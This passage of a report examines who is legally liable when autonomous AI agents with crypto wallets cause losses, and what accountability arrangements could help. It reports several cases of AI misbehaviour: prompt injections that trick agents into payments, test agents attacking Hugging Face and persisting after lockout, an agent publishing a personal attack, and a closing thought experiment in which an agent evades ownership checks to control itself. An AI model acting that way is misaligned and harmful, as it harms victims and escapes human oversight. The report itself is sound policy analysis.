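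Preparing all this would be excessive for an agent that holds $50 and posts jokes. For Magpie, with $300,000, it would have exposed quill's scheme fairly early. The prompt history would have shown that someone added a line with a payment address one morning, and the logs would have connected every later $500 purchase to that line. The claim "Magpie decides" would have been shown to be false, whoever owned the address. The file would not have revealed that quill owned the address, but a buyer could have asked to speak to one of the emerging artists.

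## Whom does the law hold responsible?

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on who is responsible when an AI agent spends money from its own wallet. Lawyers therefore argue from cases about a shopping assistant, DAOs and, most often, blockchain software with no AI and no operator. *AI Agents Can Move Money* (Jaupi, 2026) quotes the lawyer Chanté Eliaszadeh, who expects US courts to apply existing contract, negligence, product liability and fiduciary law, and says "the test for liability will usually follow control". The decisions mostly support her view, but courts have disagreed about what counts as control and when a person must have had it to be liable.

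### A shopping agent on appeal

The closest ruling on an AI agent concerns access to shopping accounts and does not involve a wallet. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute against unauthorised access to computers. Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* reports that a judge granted an injunction on 9 March 2026. She relied on an older case in which a platform could shut out another company even though users had willingly given that company their passwords.

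The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside on 4 August. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the result depended on the route the messages took. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded, on the evidence so far, that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with an agent's help and that Perplexity had not accessed them.

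Magpie has no user at a keyboard. Its program contacts other computers directly from a rented server, so under the same reasoning, whoever runs that server would probably be responsible. But the court was interpreting one statute at an early stage of one case, and it expressly declined to give makers of agents general immunity.

### Suing a group with no address

A claimant has to name a defendant and deliver the court papers, which is awkward when a creator has handed control to a DAO. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), faced this problem with Ooki DAO, which governed ordinary software for leveraged trading in cryptocurrency. A company called bZeroX had built the software and held its admin keys until 2021, when it passed control to the DAO. One founder told supporters that if regulators then demanded compliance, the founders could do nothing because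 they had given everything to the community.

In September 2022 the two founders settled with the CFTC for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO separately. The CFTC delivered the complaint through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this method of service after the CFTC had also served the founders as known token holders. He treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a category for groups that act together without forming a company. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 he entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542, a trading ban and an order to take down the website.

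The case depended on the admin keys, which token holders now controlled by voting. Nobody defended the case, so no one challenged in court the CFTC's theory that everyone who had voted with their tokens was a member. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger had objected to that theory, under which only people who take part in governance risk liability.

Private claimants have used partnership law, under which each general partner can owe all of the partnership's debts. Bovens found that kind of liability hard to reconcile with moral intuition, but it is routine in business law. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of the same trading software had lost money after a hacker obtained private keys by tricking a developer with a phishing email. A federal judge in San Diego let their negligence claim proceed against investors who held governance tokens.

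*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) reached a similar result. Lido's software pools people's ether and earns rewards on it. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money, and claimed that the tokens were unregistered securities. Judge Vince Chhabria found that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership. Three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, could be partners in it, because the complaint alleged that they took a meaningful part in running Lido. The judge dismissed a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint made no such allegation about it. At that stage he had to assume that Samuels's facts were true, so he ruled only that the case against the three firms could proceed, without deciding whether they owed Samuels money.

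If courts treat an AI agent's token holders in the same way, a person with $40 of tokens who never votes faces little risk of liability, while a creator who keeps 12 per cent of the supply and uses it to win every vote looks much more like a partner.

Courts can also let plaintiffs notify a defendant known only by a wallet address. In 2022 a New York judge allowed the exchange LCX to notify unknown hackers by sending a token, with a link to the court papers, to the address that held the stolen funds.

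### Code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot match deposits to withdrawals. It is ordinary software whose core contracts follow fixed rules. Its developers could at first change those contracts, but they irrevocably gave up that power in 2020 after a public procedure with more than a thousand volunteers. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds.

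Six users challenged the Tornado Cash sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the unchangeable smart contracts were not property because nobody could own them or exclude anyone else from using them. The ruling rested on the lack of an admin key and did not extend to contracts that somebody could still change. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025, as Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* notes.

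The court in *Van Loon* decided only whether the Treasury could block the code. It did not consider whether the people who launched the code had committed a crime or owed anyone compensation, so the case does not establish that nobody is responsible for software nobody controls. The court's reasoning also applies poorly to an agent's money, because the $300,000 in stablecoins at Magpie's address can certainly belong to someone, even if it is unclear to whom.

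A Dutch court had already taken a harsher view of one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev. In May 2024 it convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion through Tornado Cash and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev argued that the software ran by itself and that he could not stop criminals from using it. The judges in effect held him responsible anyway, because he and his colleagues had designed it that way and could have built in measures against abuse. He appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him under electronic monitoring while he prepared his case.

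In New York, prosecutors charged Pertsev's colleague Roman Storm with three conspiracies. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that a jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions evasion counts. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two counts. Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all three. She heard both sides in April 2026 without ruling, and was by then considering retrial dates late in the year, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*.

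The two sides disagree partly about which control point matters. Storm's lawyers say he wrote open-source code, did not control how others used it, and maintained a lawful service for ordinary people. Prosecutors stress that he kept working on the service and profited from it. In their view, a creator who has destroyed every key can still be liable for running the website that most customers use to reach the service.

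Failla also decided *Risley v. Uniswap*, a civil case that ended better for the developers. Buyers had lost money on fraudulent tokens that strangers issued and traded through Uniswap, an exchange built from smart contracts. In some of the frauds, the issuer took the valuable half out of a trading pool and left buyers with worthless tokens. The buyers could not identify the issuers, so they sued the company that had built the exchange. In February 2025 the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, agreed with Failla that the federal securities claims failed, but sent the state-law claims back to her. She rejected those too on 2 March 2026 (Bosch, 2026, *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits On Crypto Platform Liability*). To show that Uniswap had aided the frauds, the buyers needed to prove that it knew of them and gave substantial help, not just that it created an environment in which fraud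 could happen.

*Risley* helps someone who publishes a framework or template that strangers misuse, but it helps the creator of a particular agent less. Uniswap's contracts applied the same rules to everybody, and the issuers chose to cheat. If Magpie itself picks a forgery and recommends it, there may be no dishonest stranger whose choice comes between the creator's work and the loss.

### Deals that programs make

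US contract law covered automated trading long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew of it. Under the official commentary, the program is a tool of the person who uses it, but courts may adapt their interpretation if software comes to learn and act autonomously.

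The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, on the condition that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person whom the contract would bind. These statutes allow a program to make a valid contract but don't specify who is bound by it. Eliaszadeh starts from the view that a customer who installs an assistant is responsible for it. Magpie has no customer giving it orders, so a seller would have to show that quill or somebody else was using it to do business.

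The best-known case on a program's mistake is Singapore's *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). In April 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cut off its price data. B2C2, a trading firm, had written a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether into its own software, and the two systems made trades at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and the Court of Appeal held that this breached its contract with B2C2. Since neither program had a mind, the majority asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the code, and found no sign that he had set out to exploit such an error.

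That test works because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always did what the programmer had specified. But nobody specified the number of tokens that Lobstar Wilde sent by mistake. A court could instead consider what the developer knew about AI agents in general, or whether the recipient must have realised the payment was an error. The trial judge in Singapore acknowledged that the law may need to develop for AI systems that could be said to have a mind of their own.

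A separate problem arises when an attacker manipulates the agent. In the US, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic payments, but a customer who has been tricked into approving a payment usually counts as having authorised it. Suppose someone tells an agent to keep purchases under $2,000, and an attacker's message makes it buy something worthless for $1,900. Jaupi reports that the attack could be treated like theft of the customer's password, which would make the payment unauthorised, or the customer could be treated as having authorised the payment by giving the agent access. According to Eliaszadeh, no regulator or court has chosen between these views.

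The attacker may even escape conviction for fraud. In November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had taken about $25 million from automated trading programs on Ethereum. They had placed transactions as bait, exploited a software flaw to see other traders' private transactions, and swapped in different ones. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that wire fraud requires a materially false representation, and the judge found none. The trading programs contained no AI. An attacker who writes "your developer has approved this transfer" to an AI agent has at least made a false statement, so prosecutors might have a stronger case. If the thief is free or unknown, the victim has one more reason to pursue the creator.

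### Handling customers' money

In the United States, a money transmitter, meaning a business that accepts money from one person and passes it to another, must register with the Treasury and usually needs state licences. Under 2019 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, whether a cryptocurrency wallet provider is a money transmitter depends on who owns the funds, where they are stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment network, and whether the provider has total independent control over the funds. Software that leaves the private key with the customer does not make its developer a money transmitter. People who spend their own cryptocurrency on their own purchases are not transmitters either.

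These rules probably don't cover Magpie, which buys art with its own $300,000, but they probably would cover an agent that collected deposits and forwarded them to sellers. FinCEN says that when a decentralised application transmits money, the duties apply to the application, its owners or operators, or both. Since a program cannot register itself, regulators would presumably look for the people who own or operate it.

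Criminal law reaches further. One federal provision covers transmitting funds that a person knows come from crime, and in 2024 Judge Failla rejected Storm's argument that nobody can commit that offence without control of the funds. But in August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said the department would approve no new charges under that provision where software is truly decentralised and the developer has no custody or control of users' assets. A later official can reverse that policy.

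Congress has tried to write such protection into law. The House version of the CLARITY Act, a bill on crypto markets, included an older proposal that developers who cannot move users' assets should not count as money transmitters. The House passed the bill 294 to 134 in July 2025, but it failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) describes opposition from Democrats and a handful of Republicans, and MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* gives the vote as 49 to 50, with 60 needed. By December, Senator-elect Andy Barr, who wants liability protection for developers, was urging regulators to use the stalled bill as a blueprint.

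The bill would do little to help someone harmed by an agent. It would not necessarily protect the agent's creator from liability either, because a person with no licensing duties can still lose a negligence case.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties mainly between two parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes. Quill would plausibly be both. A creator who seals an agent completely and leaves may still be its provider, but it is hard to say that anybody is deploying it.

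On paper, the EU's AI Act covers providers anywhere who place systems on the EU market, and providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it if their systems are "high-risk". That category includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but probably not an agent that buys art or trades tokens. Providers of such agents mostly have lighter duties, such as designing them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act exempts AI systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties like that one. It relies on regulators and fines for enforcement, and gives an injured buyer no claim for damages.

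MiCA, the EU's regulation on crypto markets, requires companies that provide crypto services to obtain authorisation. According to its recital 22, services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary" should be outside its scope, while partly decentralised services remain inside. The regulation does not define "fully", and a recital guides interpretation but is not itself a rule. The same recital says the rules for issuing tokens should not apply to tokens with no identifiable issuer, although exchanges that list those tokens are still covered. An anonymous token launch can therefore fall outside a large part of MiCA.

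The main new law on compensation is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, even if no one proves they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. "Manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a creator who runs an agent commercially can qualify without selling a copy.

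Several of its rules suit an absent or evasive creator unusually well:

- If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, the manufacturer cannot escape by proving that a software defect arose after launch.
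- If nobody can identify a responsible business in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Some online marketplaces face the same rule, provided that consumers could reasonably take the marketplace for the seller.
- The three-year time limit starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, who is liable, although the claim normally expires after ten years in any case.

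A creator who gives up the power to update an agent regains one defence but is still liable for any defect present at launch.

The directive's greatest weakness here is that it covers only injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) states in its recitals that "pure economic loss" does not trigger liability by itself. If a defective agent erases the file that holds a consumer's private keys, the consumer can claim for the destroyed data and the material losses that follow, which might include the tokens the consumer can no longer access. If the agent instead sends the same tokens to a thief, the consumer probably has no claim under the directive, because the agent has destroyed nothing. Most of the losses in the known cases were of this second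 kind.

The exemption for open-source software also applies only outside commercial activity. A developer who gives a template away is probably exempt, but loses the exemption by charging for it. It is unsettled whether profiting from a token issued in an agent's name also counts as commercial activity.

Member states also have to turn the directive into national law before injured people can rely on it against a private company. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so by June 2026, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have addressed claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. This leaves such claims largely to national law, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI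 Liability* (2026). Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI systems as products. Its Law Commission proposed this on 8 October 2026 and, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), expects to report in late 2027.

### What a disclaimer can do

Under Coinbase's terms for AgentKit, an AI agent's actions through the software "are not acts of Coinbase". If the agent loses money belonging to a developer who accepted those terms, the clause will make it harder for the developer to recover the loss from Coinbase.

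The clause gives Coinbase much less protection against a stranger. A contract generally binds only the people who made it, and the follower who lost $40,000 on a forgery never agreed to AgentKit's terms. A court would look at Coinbase's conduct, such as whether it ignored a security flaw it knew about. The clause might still serve as evidence that Coinbase never presented the agent as acting on its behalf. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this bolder version of the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

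According to *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026), a senior New York enforcement attorney warned at a banking event in November that an AI agent's terms of service might not fully protect its makers if it mishandles users' funds. The attorney suggested that consumers might be able to bring product liability claims. Under the EU's product liability directive, no contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

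Even if the disclaimer does not bind the follower, the follower still needs a legal basis for a claim. American courts are reluctant to award damages for careless conduct that causes only financial loss, unless the parties had a contract or some other special relationship. The buyers in *Risley* sued for negligent misrepresentation, among other things, and lost. A stranger who relied on an agent's public post would find it hard to win a case against anyone, whatever AgentKit's terms said.

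A creator's statement that nobody can intervene is partly a warning. A clear warning can help the creator in court because a customer who understood the risk has a weaker complaint, but a false statement can seriously harm the creator. The Peraire-Bueno brothers went free because they had told nobody anything false. Quill announced that "Magpie decides" while editing the prompt. If people bought tokens because of that announcement, prosecutors would have the kind of misrepresentation that Clarke could not find in the brothers' case.

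### Could the agent itself be the defendant?

Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* explains that an AI system has no legal personality in the United States, so it cannot own assets or be sued, and courts must attribute its acts to a human or a company. This makes it uncertain who owns the money in a sealed agent's wallet. The creator, the donors and the token holders could each argue that it is theirs.

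The argument for changing this is practical. Companies are not human either, and the law lets them own property and appear in court because that is convenient. If Magpie were a legal person, the injured follower could sue it and claim against its $300,000, even if quill were dead or unknown. The court would not have to decide which of many contributors was at fault.

Even if Magpie were a legal person, a judgment against it would be worthless unless someone could take money from its wallet, and legal personality wouldn't give anyone the private key. Creators could also use an agent's legal personality to avoid liability, by giving the agent $500, letting it take large risks, and keeping the profits in their own tokens. Company law limits that abuse by requiring directors, accounts and registration, but those safeguards all need identifiable people. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against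 recognising AI systems as persons.

The law can provide part of the benefit of legal personality without granting it to AI systems. Under US law, claimants can bring some actions against a thing, such as a ship, and the government can sue to forfeit cryptocurrency whose owner is unknown. The case concerns only that property, and anyone who claims to own it has to come forward. This approach seems preferable to legal personality, at least for agents whose money a court can reach, because it treats the wallet as a source of payment without excusing anyone from responsibility.

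### Three creators of the same agent

Suppose three creators each launch a copy of the same agent, which takes deposits from consumers in California and Germany and buys digital art for them. One night, an attacker sends each copy a message that gets it to send away $5,000 every 15 minutes for ten hours, so each copy loses $200,000.

Ana, a named developer in California, holds an admin key that can pause or replace the deposit contract. An alert wakes her after two hours, when $40,000 has gone, and she goes back to sleep. Her customers have a strong negligence claim for the $160,000 lost after the alert, and a fair one for the first $40,000 if a spending cap would have been easy to add. She can in effect move the deposits by replacing the contract, so regulators would probably call her an unlicensed money transmitter. In the EU, she is a provider under the AI Act, and her service is not fully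 decentralised under MiCA. The new Product Liability Directive treats the agent as within her control, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the German customers would have to rely on German contract and tort law.

Ben, also named, has a better case than Ana, but he could well lose it. He destroyed every key six months before the attack, so he could not have intervened that night, and no court can usefully order him to stop the agent. His customers would have to show that he launched it without tests or limits that a careful developer would have used. *Van Loon* hardly helps him, because they want his money and are not trying to block his code. *Risley* helps somewhat more, since a stranger carried out the attack, but Ben offered the service and did not merely host other people's trades. He might escape money transmission rules for the period after he left, unless he still runs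 the website or collects a fee from each purchase. He could also argue from recital 22 that MiCA no longer applies. If he had told supporters, as the Ooki founder did, that he was giving up control so that regulators would have nobody to instruct, a judge would probably read the rest of his conduct in that light.

Nobody knows who launched the third copy. In law, that person's liability is the same as either Ana's or Ben's, depending on which keys still exist, but the customers cannot find that out. They can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to let them serve the papers through the agent's chat window or by sending a token to its wallet. If nobody replies, they may well obtain a default judgment for $200,000. In the Ooki DAO case, the court had a website to shut down, but this agent might have only a wallet address whose key no one can be ordered to hand over.

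The German customers would be in a stronger legal position if the copy had destroyed their data instead of sending their money away. If they had installed it from a German software shop after 8 December 2026 and it had erased the files holding their private keys, they could ask the shop to identify either a responsible business in the EU or the shop's own supplier. Once Germany has put the directive into its law, the shop itself would be liable if it named neither within a month.

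## What can be done when no creator answers?

Customers of an unknown creator could win a judgment for $200,000 and collect nothing, because nobody they can find has the key to the wallet. But an agent that rents a server and spends stablecoins depends on identifiable companies that can interrupt it, and some of them can freeze its money, even when the creator is dead or unknown. A creator can also arrange before launch for somebody else to answer for the agent, pay claims or take over its operation.

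### Companies that can interrupt an agent

A model provider can cut off an agent's access to the model it relies on, but this sometimes cuts off everyone else who uses the model too. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. A provider cannot do this to an agent that runs on downloaded weights, because nobody can recall them.

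A host can stop the server an AI system runs on. In July 2026, OpenAI was in effect the host when about 700 agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but they carried on inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's monitoring flagged them only on 19 July, six days after the lockout, and the company began shutting them down. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that the models' weights never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could always have cut the power. But a commercial host usually knows much less about what a customer's program is doing than OpenAI knew about its agents.

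Hosts can also act against a whole category of customers. In November 2022 the German company Hetzner, whose terms prohibited cryptocurrency software, cut off about a thousand nodes of the Solana blockchain. Solana kept running on other companies' machines, but an agent whose only server was at Hetzner would have stopped.

Stablecoin issuers can limit losses from a theft by freezing money. On 29 October 2026, somebody moved about $6.36 billion out of wallets belonging to the exchange Binance, most of it within 20 minutes. No AI agent is known to have been involved. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that four issuers froze about $2.67 billion in stablecoins. An emergency committee on the Arbitrum network also froze 8,426 ether and some of the network's own tokens. The attacker still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer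 controls.

The type of asset an agent holds therefore matters as much as who launched it. The issuer could freeze Magpie's $300,000 in stablecoins, but no issuer could have frozen the ether that aixbt lost. A creator who wants to avoid freezes can have the agent hold ether, but must then accept the swings in its price.

Issuers disagree about when they should freeze tokens. Tether says it froze its share of the Binance money within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). It also says it has frozen more than 7 billion of its tokens in total and returned about 1.2 billion to owners and law enforcement by issuing replacements. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said in April that his company freezes wallets only when the police or a court directs it to. PYMNTS's *Circle CEO Defends Company’s Response to Stablecoin Hacks* (2026)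 reports that critics blamed Circle for not stopping about $230 million of its tokens as they moved between blockchains for several hours after a theft from the trading platform Drift.

Speed matters a great deal to the victims. If an agent is losing $5,000 every 15 minutes, the attacker will have taken about $10,000 by the time an issuer freezes their address after half an hour, and $120,000 by the time a court order arrives after six hours. The attacker may already have exchanged that $120,000 for ether. But an issuer that acts on its own judgement will sometimes freeze an innocent person's money, and that person then has to persuade the same company that it made a mistake. A reasonable compromise would be an immediate freeze that lapses after a few days unless a court confirms it.

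Exchanges can delist an agent's token, which drives away buyers and reduces the value of any tokens the creator kept. Delisting also hurts holders who did nothing wrong. Coinbase suspended trading in XRP, a large cryptocurrency, in January 2021 after the SEC sued the company behind it, and restored trading only in July 2023, after a judge ruled partly in the company's favour. Delisting is less effective against a small agent's token, which probably trades mainly through a pool that no exchange controls.

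A social media platform can take away an agent's audience. In June 2025 X suspended the accounts of the agent framework ElizaOS and its founder. The company behind ElizaOS sued, alleging that X had shut out a competitor. Whether or not the lawsuit has merit, a platform that sells its own AI products has an interest in which other agents can post.

Hardware makers can revoke the certificates used to verify a TEE's quotes. Google publishes a list of revoked Android attestation keys, many of which had leaked, but no chip maker is known to have revoked a key to stop a particular AI agent. Revocation would make new quotes fail verification without stopping a program that is already running. An agent that needs a valid quote to unlock its disk might then be unable to restart. Other customers' programs on the same processor would also fail verification.

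These powers are blunt, and governments can use them for censorship. An agent that sends grants to dissident journalists depends on the same kinds of companies as one that launders stolen money, and a government could pressure any of them. Intermediaries can also impose consequences without hearing an explanation, so they supply only the last part of Bovens's definition of accountability. Biometric Update notes that each model provider sets its own rules for suspending users, without consistent independent oversight.

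Qu and colleagues argue that such control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread its copies across providers and countries. This is persuasive for an agent that already copies itself widely, but not for one that runs on a single rented server whose host can be identified.

### Arrangements made before launch

A registered sponsor is a named person or company that agrees to answer for an agent. TechRadar's *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, by the managing director of Estonia's e-Residency programme, proposes an identifier linking each agent to the person who deployed it. The agent's permissions could expire after one transaction, a working day or the length of a contract. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cryptographic version in which a human signs a time-limited authorisation for the agent and commits collateral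 in advance.

Expiry is especially useful when a creator disappears, because nobody has to switch the agent off. If quill's authorisation for Magpie lasted 30 days and quill died, art sellers who checked it would refuse Magpie's payments within a month. But the ledger would still accept them, so expiry works only if sellers check the authorisation or a smart contract enforces it.

Identity held in escrow would let a creator stay anonymous to the public but not to a court. The creator shows a passport to a trustee, who encrypts a copy. Software then splits the decryption key into, for example, five parts, any three of which can recover it, and sends each part to an organisation in a different country. No single organisation can leak the name, and it can still be recovered if two lose their parts. The arrangement fails if the creator has paid somebody else to show a passport. It also requires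 agreement on which courts can open the file, because anonymity can protect dissidents as well as swindlers.

Insurance can pay victims while the insurer looks for whoever was at fault. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes ETHOS, a global registry that would require insurance for moderate- and high-risk agents and reward safer ones with lower premiums. Insurers would also have a financial reason to ask about spending caps and access to keys. An agent with a 5 per cent chance each year of losing $200,000 has an expected annual loss of $10,000, so its premium would have to be higher than that. An insurer is unlikely to cover an anonymous creator, who could rob the agent and then claim for the theft. Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that ETHOS is untested and that global agreement would be difficult.

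A legal wrapper is a company or association that holds the AI agent's assets and can appear in court. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. Such a company must have a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts court papers, so plaintiffs would not need to serve them through a chat box. As first passed, the law let a DAO managed by algorithm register only if its smart contracts could be updated, so a system whose code could not be changed would not have qualified. In 2024, Wyoming created a second form for nonprofit associations, which requires at least 100 members.

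A wrapper also limits what claimants can collect, because members normally don't owe the company's debts. Qu and colleagues consider giving the agent itself a similar legal status, so that a court could fine it or order it to carry insurance. They would let authorities seize the agent's funds and would keep the people who enabled or profited from it liable, to stop creators from using that status to avoid liability.

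Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, by a bioethicist, rejects even limited legal personhood for AI agents as "responsibility laundering". It describes an agent that published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator later wrote to him anonymously and said that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. Shambaugh still had nobody he could hold accountable. If the agent had been a legal person, the operator would have had another reason to remain anonymous.

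Delaying transfers gives people time to intervene. A smart contract could pay small sums at once but hold anything above $1,000 for 48 hours, during which a guardian may pause the payment. The guardian cannot redirect the money, so the creator does not have to trust the guardian with it. A guardian could still hold up legitimate payments, which is a reason to let each pause expire after a week or two. The DAO's investors happened to have this kind of delay in 2016 and would have had little to recover without it.

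A creator can also name a successor. ERC-7878, a proposed Ethereum standard, lets the owner of tokens record a will and appoint executors. After the executors announce the owner's death and a waiting period passes, the tokens go to the heir. In a simpler arrangement, the successor receives an admin key if the creator fails to sign a message for 90 days. The successor needs the power to change the agent, because otherwise they would be responsible for an agent they can't correct.

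| Arrangement | What it contributes to accountability | Could an anonymous creator use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered sponsor | Someone to question and sue | Only if a named person agrees to stand in |
| Identity in escrow | A way for a court to find the creator | Yes, but the trustee learns the name |
| Insurance | Compensation, and an insurer who asks questions | Probably not |
| Legal wrapper | A defendant that can own assets | Partly; somebody has to deal with the registered agent |
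| Delay with a right to pause | Time to correct a payment before it is final | Yes |
| Named successor | Someone who can update the agent | Yes, though the successor may be the creator under another name |
| Bond | A penalty, and perhaps compensation | Yes, with enough money |

### How large a bond has to be

A bond needs no name, which makes it the obvious way to hold an anonymous creator to a promise. It is also expensive. As with slashed deposits, a bond $B$ deters misuse only if $pB > G$, where $G$ is the creator's gain and $p$ the chance of losing the bond. Suppose an agent holds $1 million, the creator could take all of it, and $p$ is one half. Then

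$$B > \frac{G}{p} = \frac{\$1{,}000{,}000}{0.5} = \$2{,}000{,}000.$$

The creator has to lock up more than twice the money the bond protects. Even if detection were certain ($p = 1$), the bond would have to exceed the gain. Honest creators pay for this too. If they could have earned 5 per cent a year on the $2 million, the bond costs them $100,000 a year, or a tenth of the agent's funds. A 1 per cent annual chance of losing the bond by mistake adds an average of $20,000 a year.

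The required bond is smaller if the victims can also recover the stolen money. If they recover all of it whenever the creator loses the bond, the creator keeps $G$ only with probability $1-p$, and the condition becomes

$$pB > (1-p)G.$$

In the same example, a bond just above $1 million is then enough. Reducing $G$ is usually cheaper. If a daily cap and a delay limit what the creator could take before anyone notices to $50,000, the original condition requires a bond of just over $100,000. Publishing logs and control disclosures also helps, because it raises $p$.

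In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes letting agents with no human sponsor stake their reputation instead of collateral. Xu argues that people cannot supervise millions of agents by hand, and that agents that start with no assets could otherwise never get credit. If a good reputation is worth $V$ in future income, deterrence requires $p(B+V) > G$, where $p$ is the chance of being penalized, $B$ is any collateral, and $G$ is the gain from misconduct. But $V$ can hardly exceed the cost of building an equally good reputation under a new name. That cost may be small, since a few cents can buy enough false reviews to improve an agent's score on ERC-8004's registry. Victims also receive no compensation when an agent loses its reputation.

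A bond cannot deter an outside attacker who never posted one or a creator who has died, and it cannot prevent an honest mistake like Lobstar Wilde's. In those cases the bond is useful only as a compensation fund, and somebody has to decide who receives the money. If the people who decide keep part of the bond, they have a reason to find misconduct.

### A speculative rule of inheritance

Hu and Fangting imagine an Ethereum standard, ERC-42424, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a living human owner and a designated heir. They considered ending an agent when its owner dies, but the infrastructure they imagine has no way to shut one down. Setting the agent free would leave nobody to answer for it, so they chose to have it pass to the heir.

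In the fictional scenario, a registry records deaths and notifies every agent that complies with the standard. A dead owner's heir then has a limited time to claim the owner's agent. If the heir does not, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a publicly governed commons, much as property without heirs can pass to the state.

Hu and Fangting then attack their own design over several rounds, using language models to help play both sides:

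- Thieves forge death certificates or bribe the people who confirm deaths, and the protocol transfers a living owner's agents to them.
- Somebody who has the keys suppresses news of a real death and keeps collecting the agent's income.
- An heir, or anyone else who stands to gain, has a reason to kill the owner, because the transfer follows automatically.

The defenders then require several independent witnesses, who put down deposits, to confirm each death. Transfers take time, and owners can cancel a false report by proving they are alive. The defenders also tighten the checks that owners and heirs are human, using biometric enrolment and state identity documents. These fixes work in the fiction, but each one brings back an institution that the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary.

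In the last round, the agent obeys the rules. It sets up an empty DAO, buys identity credentials on a grey market, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and names a new wallet it controls as the verified human heir. When the real owner dies, the agent inherits control of itself, while the registry lists a verified human as its owner. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest never ends, because defenders can only keep strengthening the checks, and an agent that passes them can always become its own owner. They add that compliance would be voluntary on an open blockchain.

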